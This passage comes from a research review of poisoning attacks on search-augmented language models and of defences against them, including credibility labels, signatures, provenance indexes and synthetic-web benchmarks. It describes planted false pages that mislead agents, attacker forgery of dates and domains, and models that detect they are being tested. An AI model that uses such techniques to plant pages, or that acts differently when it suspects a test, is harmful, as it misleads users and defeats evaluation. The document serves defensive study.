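Real training data come with a natural tag, the web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with this method, called MeCo, scored as well on ten standard tests as one trained on 50% more text without addresses.

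It would be natural to conclude that the model had learned which sites to trust, but a comparison of different labels points elsewhere:

| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

Random strings worked as well as real domains, and topics worked nearly as well. The model seems to benefit from labels that show which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest it may still learn that some groups are more useful than others, but they didn't test whether it relies on one source over another when the two conflict. They also trained each model only once, though they expect little variation between runs.

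Putting a web address in front of a question changed the MeCo model's answers. On one test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address, 53.6% with that of the forum 4chan and 54.7% with no address. Inventing a suitable address for each test raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2. This makes MeCo models easier to steer, but it also suggests a convincing fake domain could influence them.

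Later studies give a mixed picture of the method:

- *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in tests on artificial languages that labels in training made models worse at interpreting short prompts.
- *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a benefit only when the prompt included five worked examples, and could not reproduce MeCo's results. Adding quality scores to the addresses made the model worse than ordinary training.
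- *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels let a model match ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after only 60 billion, while coarse labels didn't speed it up.

These studies measured general ability. Ahdritz and Kleiman think training with addresses might improve media literacy, but their test didn't include a model trained this way. Even if it worked, the model would learn a site's reputation at the time of training. That reputation wouldn't reflect a later change in the domain's ownership, or show which pages on a good site are out of date.

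### Training a model to follow credibility labels

A developer can also attach a rating to each document and train the model to use it. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) did this with about 15,000 examples whose documents were labelled "high", "medium" or "low" credibility. The labels came from the retriever's scores for how well each text matched the question. The model could therefore learn to use the labels, but not to judge whether a source was credible. A planted page that closely matched the question would get a "high" label.

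The method did badly in a later comparison. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on questions that require facts from several documents. Even with perfect labels, only 5.8% of its answers on the HotpotQA question set exactly matched the correct one. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model tended to add long explanations, which this measure counts as errors. It scored 21.5% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for overlapping words, still below the other methods in the comparison. The low score is partly due to its long answers, and doesn't show that training on labels can't work.

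The same study shows how much accuracy depends on who assigns the labels. The researchers added one false document per question and compared perfect labels with ratings by a language model. The table gives the share of exact matches for Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA. Without false documents, the share was 49.9%.

| Method | Perfect labels | Labels from a model |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.3% | 19.3% |
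| Showing the labels in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| CrAM, which weakens the model's attention to low-rated documents | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG, which rates single facts instead of documents | 53.4% | 40.3% |

Even a line in the prompt almost removed the damage when the labels were perfect. Every defence lost 10 to 17 percentage points with labels from a model, and the more elaborate CrAM did worse than the prompt. Dropping the documents with low ratings gave 38.6%. The accuracy of the labels therefore seems to matter more than how a defence uses them.

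(ReliableRAG's own ratings come from a model that considers whether each fact is plausible. An old notice period would look perfectly plausible.)

Training can also target a particular weakness. Schuster and colleagues, for example, used fine-tuning to counter the influence of repeated claims, and *EchoSpec* (2026) applies the same idea to search agents.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is much harder to forge than a label or a name. The signer computes a hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. The reader still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the claimed publisher, and a certificate from a trusted third party can provide one.

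A valid signature shows who signed the text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true or current. If the solicitor's firm had signed its article in 2019, the signature would still be valid today. A firm that plants a false deadline can also sign it, under its own name or that of its invented institute.

Signatures are more useful for cleaning up after an attack. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's *RAGtrap*, the operator of a RAG collection signs a record for each passage when it enters the collection. The record contains the web address, the name of the source, a hash of the passage, the time and the results of any automatic checks. Because the operator signs it, not the publisher, the signature proves only what the operator recorded on arrival. The researchers say it doesn't certify that a passage is safe.

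If someone notices that an assistant gave a false notice period, the operator can compute the hash of the suspicious passage and look up its source. If the source turns out to be compromised, the operator can delete everything else that came from it. The lookup takes less than a tenth of a millisecond and needs no language model. In a test with 500 poisoned passages, the system found the source of all but five. It returned no result for those five because their exact text had also come from a legitimate source.

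The lookup works only if the text exactly matches what is stored. When the researchers slightly changed half of the passages, as might happen if an investigator copied them from a log of answers, the system traced only 50%. Recording which stored passages the model read for each answer avoids this problem.

Kapelinski and Kreutz also compared two ways of removing planted passages from 206 documents that also contained honest ones. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 passages, of which 672 were honest. Deleting passages by source removed all 618 planted passages and no honest ones.

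That score was perfect because the researchers had given all the planted passages a source name of their own. On the web, an attacker who breaks into the ministry's site or posts on a forum publishes under the same domain as everyone else there. In RAGtrap's sample record, the source name is the domain, so deleting by source would also remove the ministry's genuine pages. More specific source names, such as one for each forum account, would help if the site reveals them.

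AI search services could use the same kind of index to clear the stored copies they reuse for later questions. But RAGtrap isn't designed to detect poisoned or outdated pages, so it blocks none of them until someone reports a problem.

### Signatures from publishers

A signature from the publisher would give a model more information than one from the operator, because it could show that a copy of the ministry's page on another site is genuine. The best-known standard for this is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA. Content Credentials attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a file, and has mainly been used for images, video and audio.

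Web text is harder to verify because search tools often pass on only extracts, and a signature for a whole article can't be checked against an extract. The search service would have to check the page first and pass the result to the model, but none of the search tools described at the start has a field for that.

Signing each passage separately would solve the problem of extracts, but an attacker could then quote a signed sentence and leave out a qualification that follows it, such as "This rule applied until 2022."

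Someone also has to establish which keys belong to real publishers. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of certificates from news organisations whose identity it has verified. Another scheme, trust.txt, doesn't need signed articles. A publisher puts a file on its domain that names the associations it belongs to, and each association publishes a file that names its members. Software can check that the two files agree. A fake local newspaper can claim to belong to a press association, but it can't add itself to the association's list. It could set up its own association, though, so someone still has to decide which associations to trust.

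The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders started, checks more than a publisher's identity. Outside auditors examine the publisher's editorial procedures, such as how it corrects errors. That is better evidence of quality, but like a site rating, it applies to the whole publisher, so it also covers articles that are wrong or old.

An expiry date on a web page's signature can show that a copy is recent, but not that anyone has checked the text recently. Signed HTTP exchanges, a format that Google's Chrome browser began to support in 2019, let a publisher sign a page so that other servers can deliver it. The signature lasts at most seven days, so nobody can pass off a month-old copy as the current page. But the publisher's server can renew the signature automatically, just as it can change a "last updated" line, without anybody rereading the text.

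A signed statement that a page no longer applies would be more useful. The large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested handled old evidence almost perfectly once the prompt stated when that evidence had lapsed. But this would help the tenant only if someone at the solicitor's firm noticed that the law had changed and added such a statement to a seven-year-old article.

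## How can an artificial web test these signals fairly?

To test whether a date or a site rating protects a model, researchers need to know which pages are false, and on the live web they often don't. They also can't easily tell whether a model took its answer from a page or from memory. Two real pages with different domains usually differ in wording, length and age as well. Planting false pages online to test models could also mislead people.

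Many researchers therefore write their own pages. They then know the truth, can invent facts that no model has memorised, and can change one cue while keeping everything else the same. But a generated web can contain patterns that the real web lacks, and a model may do well or badly because of them.

### A small web of invented facts

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used GPT-5 to generate four separate worlds with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites. For each topic, GPT-5 produced a set of facts, articles describing those facts from different perspectives, and plausible false claims. By design, 43% of the sites had low credibility.

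One question asks for the maximum penalty that an invented law sets for running an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles give the right answer, $2.5 million. The model can open any article and run searches, which return ten results at a time. In the attack condition, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search's results. For this question, the false article cites an invented study and says the penalty is $8.7 million.

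To exclude memorised answers, the researchers asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and dropped any it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions. When the facts are invented, lucky guesses are a bigger danger than memory, and the filter removes only some of the questions that can be guessed. For example, a question that a model guesses right half the time has a 31% chance of staying in the test.

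The table shows how often models and people gave the right answer.

| | No planted article | False article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People (50 questions) | 98% | 93% |

GPT-5 lost 47 points, although the true articles were still there and it could use its tools up to 100 times. It used them 6.6 times per question with the planted article and 6.5 times without it, so the conflict didn't make it search more.

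Two other models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition, so we can't tell from their results what the attack did. This is odd for o4-mini, which rarely chose the wrong source in Ahdritz and Kleiman's test of contradictions. A fault in the set-up may be the cause.

The human scores show that the questions are answerable, and Shah and Ozgur use them only for that. Comparing them with the models' scores would slightly favour people. The researchers told participants that the world was synthetic and that some articles might be plausible but false, but warned the models only that not every source is reliable. Each question also appeared twice, once per condition, so a participant who first saw the version without the planted article might have remembered the answer.

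### Which cues does it test?

The paper lists several cues a careful reader could use. True claims appear in several articles, while the planted claim usually appears in only one. The planted article cites studies that no other article mentions. Some sites publish more errors than others, and articles cite each other. Each search result shows a title, a snippet and a domain, but no date.

| Cue | How it appears in the test | Does the test isolate its effect? |
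|---|---|---|
| Agreement between articles | Supports the true answer | No, it never supports a false one |
| Domain | Shown in search results | No, the researchers never change it alone |
| A site's record | Some sites are less accurate | No, and a model must read several articles to notice it |
| Search rank | The planted article always comes first | No, a false article never moves to a lower rank |
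| Date | Articles have dates, but search results don't show them | No |

The planted article is always false, ranked first and written for the topic of the question, so the 47-point loss measures the combined effect of all three. Replacing it with a true article written for the same topic would show how much of the loss came from the falsehood, and moving the false article to tenth place would show the effect of rank. Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that they didn't test lower ranks.

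The benchmark shows that one persuasive article can mislead a search agent even when better evidence is available, but it can't show whether the agent would have used a date or domain, or whether either would have helped.

### Invented domains have no reputation

Every site in the Synthetic Web's worked example has an address ending in .example, which is reserved for documentation, so nobody can register such an address. A model can judge these sites only by how their names sound, as with regulatorywire.example or ai-policy-watch.example. It can't use incoming links, expert ratings or years of accurate reporting, because none exist. The newspapers and agencies that Schuster and colleagues invented have the same limit.

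Real domains make the results harder to interpret because the model has already learned about them in training. If a researcher puts an invented story under the name of Reuters, a model may trust the story because of the agency's record, or doubt it because its training data doesn't mention the event. Either reaction could be sensible, but the test can't separate the effect of the agency's record from the effect of the missing event.

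Eldifrawi and colleagues predicted the credibility of 300 real news sites and, as a compromise, included 30 that had appeared only after the release of the models they tested. For another 30, which were well known, they used only articles published after the models' release. Llama 3.3 couldn't identify these 60 sites from their articles. A new site has real links and a real owner, but the model wasn't trained on it. The drawback is that researchers need more new sites for every new model.

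Another option is to invent an agency and give it an address that ends in .gov. The model will have learned nothing about the agency in training, but it may have learned that only US government bodies can register .gov names.

### When false pages sound different

Shah and Ozgur wanted false articles without superficial giveaways. Yet the headline of the planted article in their worked example begins "What the Treasury Doesn't Want You to Know". A reader could reject the article for its tone without checking the penalty anywhere else.

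Differences in style can also make a useless cue look effective. Suppose a researcher generates 100 true pages and 100 false ones to test whether an author's name helps identify true pages. The generator writes 80 of the true pages as news articles and 20 as blog posts, and does the reverse for the false pages. News articles name an author 90% of the time and blog posts 10% of the time, whether or not they are true.

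| Pages | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All pages** | | | |
| Author named | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| No author | 26 | 74 | 26% |
| **News articles** | | | |
| Author named | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| No author | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| **Blog posts** | | | |
| Author named | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| No author | 18 | 72 | 20% |

A filter that keeps only pages with a named author raises the share of true pages from 50% to 74%, so the name seems to have a likelihood ratio of almost 3. But the filter makes no difference among news articles alone or among blog posts alone. It works only because the generator wrote most of the false pages as blog posts. An attacker who writes a news article and invents an author would get past it.

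### Real articles are harder to tell apart

Ahdritz and Kleiman checked their generated documents against 413 pairs of real news articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. Each pair covered the same topic, with one article from Reuters and one from a site that Wikipedia or the fact-checker PolitiFact considered unreliable. Because the tested models might remember the news, a language model added a made-up detail to both articles, such as the colour of a politician's shirt, and made it different in each. The tested models had to give the detail from the Reuters article.

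The baseline for the error rates was the average for all the generated pairs, which included encyclopedia entries and fan fiction. The closest match is the set of generated pairs that each contain a *New York Times* article and a text from an unknown source.

| Model | Real pairs | Generated, *New York Times* and unknown | Generated, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 43.0% | 32.3% |
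| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 16.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 6.7% | 9.3% |

All three models did worse on the real pairs than on the average generated pair. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the generated documents were easier to tell apart because a newspaper article and a 4chan post differ more in style than two real news articles do. The closer comparison supports this for GPT-4o and Gemini, but the gap disappears for Llama.

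Gemini's result should also be read differently, because the test counts "I don't know" as an error and Gemini gave that answer for 22% of the real pairs. It therefore rarely repeated the unreliable site's version. When the researchers asked why it had answered this way, it usually said that the articles conflicted, and in one case it added that Reuters was more trustworthy.

### Matching and cleaning the pages

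One way to avoid differences in style is to make each false page from a true one. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to change real passages as little as possible, for example by altering a year or turning "was not convicted" into "was convicted". The false passage keeps nearly all the wording and the neutral tone of the original. This works well for wrong facts but less well for advertising a product that doesn't exist, because there is no true page about it to edit.

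Chen and colleagues faced that problem in SearchGEO. GPT-5.4-mini wrote their planted pages, using the top real results for each request as a model. The researchers then reviewed all 264 attack files, which contained 528 invented sources, and found traces that would have been hard to spot in a single page:

- Phrases, authors' names and address formats recurred across files, and publication dates clustered together.
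- Some addresses contained the test's own task numbers, and others used the placeholder ending .example.
- In 14 of the 44 tasks, an invented brand had the same name as a real product, so a model might have rejected it because it knew the real one.
- Some pages weakened their own advertising with phrases such as "alongside other options".

The researchers corrected all of these, but one difference between real and planted pages remained. About 30% of the real results contained only a snippet because paywalls and other restrictions had blocked the full text. Chen and colleagues warn that shorter results may have affected the success rates. If planted pages more often came with full text, a model could have favoured them because they contained more information.

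To check whether it mattered that GPT-5.4-mini had written the attack pages, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of them and tested GPT-5.4-mini again. At most one of the 308 cases had a different outcome, so GPT-5.4-mini hadn't resisted the attacks just because it recognised its own writing. The check is weaker evidence about models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which might be especially easy to fool with text by GPT-5.4-mini. The paper also counts changed outcomes out of all 308 cases, although Claude rewrote only a sample.

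A simpler and more conclusive check was to run the models without planted pages. No model recommended an attacker's product in 572 such runs, so the planted pages caused the recommendations of those products during attacks.

### Does a detectable difference matter?

A researcher can also use software that ignores meaning to look for leftover differences. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) audits GooseReason, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training models. The right answers come from real documents and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model could learn to recognise human writing instead of learning the subject.

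Xin trained a classifier on five surface measurements, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. It scored 0.562 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On computer code it scored 0.416, worse than guessing. In a hand-checked sample of ten code questions, the wrong answers differed from the right one by a single symbol or number, so their surface statistics were almost identical.

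A low score is only partly reassuring, because a language model can detect much more than five measurements capture. Xin also tested whether models use the difference. Xin trained one copy of a small model on the original questions and another on a version in which a language model had reworded both the right and wrong answers. Both copies then answered reworded questions, with and without one wrong answer restored to its original wording. Restoring that answer lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for the copy trained on the original questions and 2.7 for the other, so training on the original questions had not made the model more vulnerable.

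Xin concludes that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a detectable difference. The distinction is useful, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The two copies answered only 19–30% of the four-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. We can't learn much about how models solve a task they have barely learned. Xin also trained each copy only once, for only 60 steps, and acknowledges that longer training might give a different result.

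### Cues that give away the answer

A cue can also match the right answer so well that the model doesn't need to read the pages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* found this in the dates of two earlier test sets, *HoH* and LongSeal. Nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one, so a model could do well by always choosing the newest document. Hu and colleagues avoided this in their own test by adding misleading pages with newer dates.

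The false pages also had obviously fake domains that gave them away, except in the domain swap described earlier. Without such a swap, a test can't distinguish a model that weighs a cue sensibly from one that follows it blindly.

Shah and Ozgur also made credibility easier to judge by leaving out sites of medium credibility, because models had struggled to distinguish them from good and bad sites in early trials. This gave clearer results but removed a difficulty that models face on the real web.

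### How many pages should be false?

False pages are much more common in many tests than on the web. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sampled 8,933 top search results for ordinary questions and found that 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) looked for security threats and found 439 malicious domains among the 125,555 that search engines had returned (about 0.35%). In the Synthetic Web, however, 43% of the sites had low credibility, and Eletter and colleagues tested models with sets of passages that were 50% or 100% false.

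The proportion of false pages matters for judging a defence. Suppose a filter flags 80% of false pages and 10% of true ones. If half of 1,000 pages are false, it flags 400 false pages and 50 true ones, so 89% of its warnings are right. If 43 of the 1,000 are false, it flags 34 false pages and 96 true ones, so 26% of its warnings are right.

When every page is false, the best defence may be to ignore the web. In the test by Eletter and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had an average factuality score of 75.9% from memory and 39.9% with false passages. Their defence raised the second score to 78.0%, mostly by blocking the passages and letting the model answer from memory. Answering from memory wouldn't help, though, with a question about a law that changed after the model was trained.

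A test with very few false pages can also mislead, because attackers may pick questions that few good pages answer. It would be better to test a defence with several shares of false pages, such as 1%, 5% and 50%. Dong and colleagues simulate a single attack realistically by placing one false page among real search results, but they keep only test cases in which the page had already misled a baseline agent. Their attack success rates would therefore probably be lower for false pages in general.

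### Tests that grow old

A planted page with a fixed date becomes outdated as time passes. Dong and colleagues avoid this by generating each false page with the date of the test. They point out that one outdated page among several current ones would be an unrealistic threat.

Reference answers can also go out of date. Hu and colleagues reviewed the reference answers in three sets of real questions about changing facts. Of the faulty ones, 76% had been overtaken by changes since they were recorded, and another 10% no longer had support on the source page. When the answer has changed, a model that finds the new one is marked wrong.

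In an invented world, the right answers don't change over time, but the dates can still become outdated. Shah and Ozgur told their human participants that the world was set in the future, but the law in their example dates from 2026, so a newer model would treat it as a current or past law. Test pages can also end up in a model's training data. Ahdritz and Kleiman reduce that risk with a generator that can produce new agencies, crimes and disasters whenever necessary.

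### Models that suspect a test

An unfamiliar law, a future date or an address ending in .example might make a model suspect a test. It could then check sources more carefully than usual, or treat the question as a game in which any answer will do. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that models occasionally suspected that the facts were fictional. They add that models might react the same way to real events after their training, as Gemini 3 did in the reports from users.

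*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses two methods to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested. One is to count how often the model mentions being tested in its reasoning or answer. The other is to ask it directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. The second method needs real transcripts for comparison, because a model may call everything a test. It also measures only what a model can work out when asked, and the model might never consider the question on its own.

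Counting how often a model mentions being tested requires a definition of a mention. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a language model rates each transcript from 1 to 7, and a score of 4 or more counts as awareness of being tested. A transcript that uses the word "test" doesn't always score that high. Such ratings can't detect a suspicion that the tested model doesn't write down.

Discarding the transcripts in which the model suspects a test would make it look more gullible than it is, because a model that notices something wrong with a planted page may both reject the page and wonder whether it is in a test. It is better to vary what arouses suspicion, for example by running the same pages with .example addresses and with ordinary-looking ones. If the results differ, the addresses are affecting more than the model's view of the source.

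Tests of web search can be harder for a model to recognise as tests than evaluations of dangerous behaviour, which often need unusual, high-stakes scenarios. A web search test can use a question that many people ask, such as how much notice a landlord must give.

### Eight versions of one page

A crossed design, in which every value of one feature appears with every value of the others, avoids most of these confounds. Liao and Cao used a small crossed design. They wrote a well-sourced and a poorly sourced version of each news article, with lengths that differed by at most 8%, and showed models each version under the names of good and bad outlets. In their main model, the outlet's name affected the credibility score about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did.

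Even so, the highly rated outlets always had the layout of a serious newspaper, and the others always looked like tabloids. The test therefore also included pages with an invented newspaper name or none at all, to measure the effect of layout separately.

A test of domains and dates needs to vary a page's accuracy, domain and date independently. Suppose an invented American city has required eight weeks' notice since 2015. A researcher writes a page that says so, then makes a false version by changing "eight" to "two". Each version appears either at the city's .gov address or on an unknown site, with a date from this month or from 2019. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pages. The researcher shows the model one of them per conversation, always with the same four other search results, one of which gives the right notice period.

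The table shows invented results. Each figure is the share of trials in which the model gives the notice period stated on the page.

| Address and date | True page | False page |
|---|---|---|
| .gov, this month | 92% | 90% |
| .gov, 2019 | 84% | 82% |
| Unknown site, this month | 76% | 58% |
| Unknown site, 2019 | 68% | 50% |

Averaging the four figures for each address gives 87% for .gov and 63% for the unknown site, so the .gov address adds 24 points. Calculated the same way, a recent date adds 8 points and true content adds 10. The date's effect is a bias in this case, because the rule hasn't changed since 2015.

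The averages hide how much the gap between true and false pages depends on the address. In the table, the model follows the true page on the unknown site 18 points more often than the false one, so it is probably comparing the page with the other results. At the .gov address the gap is only 2 points, because the model has almost stopped checking.

A simpler test that put true pages only at the .gov address and false pages only on the unknown site would have missed this. With recent dates, it would have shown 92% against 58%, and the researcher might have concluded that the model was good at spotting falsehoods.

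The test needs many questions. With 200 questions, each in all eight versions, each figure in the table would have a margin of error of up to about 7 points. The effects of the address and the date would have margins of about 5 points, and the difference between 18 and 2 points would have a margin of about 10. The researcher should also vary the page's position in the results.

A second set of questions should ask about rules that changed between 2019 and now. The old page was correct when written but is now outdated, so a good model should give it less weight. Both sets are necessary because models in the fixed-evidence test by Ahmed and colleagues often gave the same answer whether or not the old rule still applied.

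### Baselines, forgeries and real pages

Two simple baselines can show whether the crossing worked. The first gives a model only the addresses and dates and asks which pages are true. Because each cue appears equally often on true and false pages, the model should be right half the time. A higher score means the cues still reveal which pages are true.

The second baseline gives the model only the text of a single page. The model should also be right half the time here, because nothing in an invented city's rules makes eight weeks more plausible than two. A higher score means that the wording reveals which pages are false, or that the true answers are easier to guess.

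The researcher can then act as an attacker and forge one cue at a time, starting with the false page on the unknown site with the 2019 date, which misleads the model in 50% of trials. Typing a new date raises this to 58%. Further versions could put the city's name at the top, use a domain that looks like the city's, claim that the city has confirmed the rule, or combine all of these changes. Each addition needs a control of the same length without the cue, which the AuthChain experiment lacked.

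The false page at the real .gov address is a separate case, because the attacker would normally have to break into the city's website. If attackers manage this for 2 of every 100 recent false pages, the model repeats about 59% of them (0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 58%). If they could do this every time, the model would repeat 90%. The crossed design measures how strongly a model relies on a cue, but whether that reliance protects the model depends on how often the cue appears on true and false pages on the web.

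Finally, researchers need to check the results on real pages. Liao and Cao found that their model's preference for certain outlets also appeared with screenshots of seven real news sites. For dates and domains, a researcher could collect archived pages about laws that changed after a model's training, show the model the old and new versions with their real addresses, and then change only the date or the domain. If a cue matters in the invented city but not on the archived pages, the effect may come from how the researcher built the test.

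Archives are a good source of outdated pages but a poor source of poisoned ones. The known poisoned pages are those that somebody caught, so they are probably easier to recognise than the undetected ones still online.
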